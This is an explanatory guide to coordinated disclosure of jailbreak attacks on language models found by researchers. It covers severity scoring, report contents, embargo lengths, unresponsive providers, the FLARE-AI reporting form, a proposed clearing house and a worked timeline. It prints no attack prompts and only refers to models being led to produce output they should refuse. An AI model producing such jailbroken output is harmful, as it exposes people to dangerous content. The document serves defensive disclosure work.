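*V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models affected, *R* the share of subjects for which the attack can be adapted, and *F* the average fidelity of the answers. The attack in the worked example affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has 80 per cent fidelity, which gives a score of 6.95. If it affected all the companies and models, it would score 8.4. The formula has no separate term for how dangerous the subject is, so it is a better guide to how many providers need a report than to how urgently they need it.

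### What to put in the report

The authors can use the test in the previous section to decide which providers count as affected. They should prepare every message before sending any, then send them all on the same day. If the reports go out over three weeks, the last provider loses three weeks of the embargo, and those told earlier get an unearned advantage.

Companies and reporting bodies differ widely in what they ask for. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that one of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields while one from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted short forms, and people who receive reports wanted enough detail to decide what to do first. A jailbreak report can satisfy both groups if it opens with a short summary and puts the evidence underneath.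 It should contain:

- a plain description of what the model did that it should have refused, so that support staff can pass the report to the right team;
- the publication date, what the paper will reveal, and whether anyone has already made the attack public;
- the prompts, complete conversations and settings that engineers need to reproduce the attack;
- the model, version, channel, country and date of each test;
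- the number of attempts and successes, and what counted as a success;
- the authors' judgement of severity and their reasons for it;
- the other models on which the attack worked, and a clear statement if nobody has tested it on the recipient's model;
- a contact who will answer questions during the embargo.

The publication date belongs near the top of the report because the form may have no field for it. People who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is public, or soon will be, to decide how urgent it is. Only two of the 12 systems, those of CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability programme, include a question about this.

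The report should include no more harmful output than the provider needs. If an answer contains instructions for a weapon, researchers can describe it, black out the critical parts and offer the rest through a secure channel. Sexual images of children need different treatment because possessing them or sending them to a company may be illegal, even as evidence. Researchers who come across them should not attach anything and should get legal advice about which authority to tell.

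### Choosing a publication date

There is no standard embargo for jailbreaks, and the periods that people in neighbouring fields use measure different things.

| Source | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel's security team | Up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | Delay after a robust fix exists |
| Stanley's projects, discussed on the oss-security list | At most 90 days | Embargo on a reported flaw |
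| CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks | 50 days for five companies, 38 and 17 for the other two | Actual time between notice and publication |
| Transluce | Generally no more than 60 days | Time from notice to publication, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Lent and colleagues | 60 to 90 days | Recommended time from notice to publication |

Sixty days is a sensible default for a serious attack because it fits both Transluce's policy and the advice of Lent and colleagues. However, none of these figures is based on evidence about how long providers take to patch a jailbreak.

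Researchers can shorten the waiting period before publication if other people are already using the attack, since secrecy then protects fewer people. They can extend it if a provider describes a specific fix and says when it will be ready. An extension for one provider should apply to all of them, because publication exposes every service on which the attack still works. But one slow company shouldn't be able to delay the paper repeatedly, so after one extension the researchers can publish the finding without the prompts.

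Research groups can also set a disclosure deadline before they find anything. Transluce wrote its policy to meet an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. A university group that does this can show an angry company that it gives everyone the same deadline.

### When nobody answers

Providers fail to reply often enough that authors should plan for it. If two weeks pass after the first message without a reply, authors should try again through another route and repeat the publication date. Rivasseau, for example, got a useful reply from Anthropic only after writing to individual researchers there.

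If that fails too, the next step is to contact a coordinator. Lent and colleagues explain that the security field set up emergency response teams such as CERT/CC partly to handle flaws with no obvious route to a responsible company. A researcher who expects criminals to use such a flaw may decide to tell only a response team or another trusted group. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reporting routes, and even fewer knew of the coordinators.

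A coordinator may have better contacts, but it can't force a company to reply, as CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks showed. The publication date should therefore stay the same while the coordinator tries to get an answer. If a provider still hasn't answered by then, the authors can publish the finding, withhold the prompts and say in the paper when they contacted the provider.

### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearing house

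FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system that Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes these steps easier. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers yes to the last question, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear. The user has to fill in only 6 fields but can fill in up to 30.

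The software then produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read. The user can download it without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. Reporters can stay anonymous, which only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey allowed. FLARE-AI also accepts every kind of flaw, so nobody has to work out first whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues took this broad approach from a 2025 proposal on flaw disclosure that Longpre led.

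The main limit is that delivering a report doesn't make anyone act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI, but point out that it is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to engage. Some reports are sent to the companies' ordinary email addresses, where they may get the same automated reply as any other email. During development, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their feedback led to changes to confusing terms and missing options. That is good evidence that people can use the form, but little evidence of how providers will respond.

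The system may also suit some providers better than others. Most of the experts came from North American and European organisations, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for particular regulators, such as the EU AI Office, but several of the organisations that receive its reports can forward them to the relevant authorities.

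In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed going further, with an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade them against a rubric written with input from all the leading companies. Outside specialists would check the most serious outputs. The clearing house would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the companies.

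A reasonable disclosure process would also include publishing how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would help researchers judge whether an embargo is worthwhile.

The proposal has weaknesses. The companies would pay for the body that grades their failures, so it would need rules to protect its independence. Identity checks would deter people who find jailbreaks under a pseudonym, including some of the most skilled. The clearing house would also hold a large collection of working attacks, which FLARE-AI avoids by storing nothing. And it would have no obvious power over a company that refused to take part. These problems look manageable, since CERT/CC has faced several of them for decades. For now, though, the authors have to do most of the clearing house's work.

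### Retesting, release and the paper

The authors should retest once soon after sending the reports and again shortly before the final version is due. They should send the reports first because providers need them whatever the retest shows, and because the reports explain the burst of suspicious prompts that the retest will produce.

The authors can then use the retest results to help decide what to release. If the attack still works on any major service, the prompts should normally stay out of the paper, its supplementary files and any public code. If it fails everywhere, the authors have more freedom, but an old prompt may work again after an update.

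The paper should include the dates of the tests and reports, the providers notified, their responses, the latest retest and what the authors have withheld. If they left out a provider, they should explain why. These details let readers judge the authors' conduct and help the next group know what to expect from each company. Lent and colleagues note that coordinated disclosure in software normally includes advice on protection as well. A jailbreak paper should therefore tell businesses that use the affected models what they can do, such as screening prompts or restricting what the model can access.

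All of this has to happen before the authors post a preprint, an early version of the paper they put online themselves. Lent and colleagues count open-access publication as public disclosure, whether of a conference paper or a preprint. An embargo that ends on the day of the conference is useless if the paper has been online since the day of submission.

### What conferences require

Conferences are well placed to enforce a process like this because their reviewers read the paper before most other people do. Most of the security conferences that Happe and Cito compared already require or encourage coordinated disclosure, so their reviewers can cite a rule.

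General codes of ethics help less. Lent and colleagues say that papers at major conferences must follow the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, but that the code can't give exact guidance for every problem, so researchers have to rely on their own judgement. All the papers in their survey passed peer review without reporting coordinated disclosure. If a conference wants authors to notify providers, it probably needs to ask for the notification dates on the submission form.

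Anonymous review complicates disclosure because some reviewers work for the companies that would receive the reports, and a reviewer who saw both the report and the paper would know who wrote it. The authors can reduce this risk by leaving the paper's title and the conference's name out of the report. They can give the dates and the companies in the anonymous submission, and keep the correspondence for the conference's organisers in case somebody doubts the account.

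### The invented case on a calendar

If the reviewer's question arrives on 25 May and the conference will publish the paper on 15 September, the authors still have time to do nearly everything they should have done in March.

| Date | What the authors do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Collect the March records, assess severity and list the affected providers | The reports depend on all three |
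| 27 May | Send nine reports, naming 15 September as the publication date | All the providers get the same 111 days |
| 28 May | Retest on the four services and send each provider its result | A current example is more useful than one from March |
| 10 June | Write again, by another route, to anyone who has not replied | Two weeks is long enough for a first answer |
| 24 June | Ask CERT/CC to reach the providers that are still silent | This leaves a coordinator 83 days |
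| July | Remove the prompts, and ask a colleague to try rebuilding the attack from the draft | There is still time to rewrite the method section |
| 20 August | Retest again | The result can go into the final version |
| 24 August | Submit the final version with a full account of the disclosure | Readers learn what happened and when |

The account could be short. A real one would name the companies:

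> We tested the attack in March on four hosted services but did not notify the providers until 27 May, after a reviewer raised the question. We then sent the prompts to those four providers, to one developer whose model we had not tested, and to the developer and three hosts of an open-weight model. Six of the nine replied. On 20 August the attack still worked on two of the four services. We are withholding the prompts but will show them to qualified researchers on request.

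The first date is slightly embarrassing, so the authors may be tempted to leave it out. They should keep it, because readers who see only "we notified the providers before publication" would assume the companies heard in March.

If the conference rejects the paper, the providers still have the reports, and the authors can send them a new publication date. The authors should not post the paper anywhere else before 26 July, 60 days after the reports.

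The authors can't undo the delay between March and 27 May. During those months, anyone who found the same attack could use it on four services whose engineers had no warning. The authors also can't add details they failed to save in March, such as the exact version of each model.

Much less can be repaired if the authors posted a preprint with the prompts when they submitted in May. The providers have lost their head start, and an embargo on material that anyone can read is pointless. The authors should send the reports that day, with a link to the preprint and the date it went online, so that the providers can search their logs for later uses of the attack. They should also replace the preprint with a version that has no prompts and take down any public code. This will keep the prompts from some later readers, but public archives often keep earlier versions, and the authors can't recall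 copies that people have downloaded. They can still hold back anything they haven't published, such as a stronger form of the attack. In the final paper, they should say that they notified the providers after posting the preprint.

The reviewer can fairly ask the authors for the dates of the March tests and the model versions tested, a list of the providers they notified and when, and a retest or a good reason for not running one. The reviewer can also reasonably ask them to explain how they judged severity and to remove the prompts until the providers have had time to respond. If they refuse to notify anyone about a serious attack, the reviewer should refer the paper to the conference's organisers, who can require them to notify the providers before accepting it.

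Demanding proof that all the providers have patched the attack would be unfair, since the authors would then, in effect, need the providers' permission to publish. A retest in which the attack still works is also not a reason to reject the paper. The reviewer shouldn't contact the providers, since the manuscript is confidential and the authors can send the reports themselves within a day.
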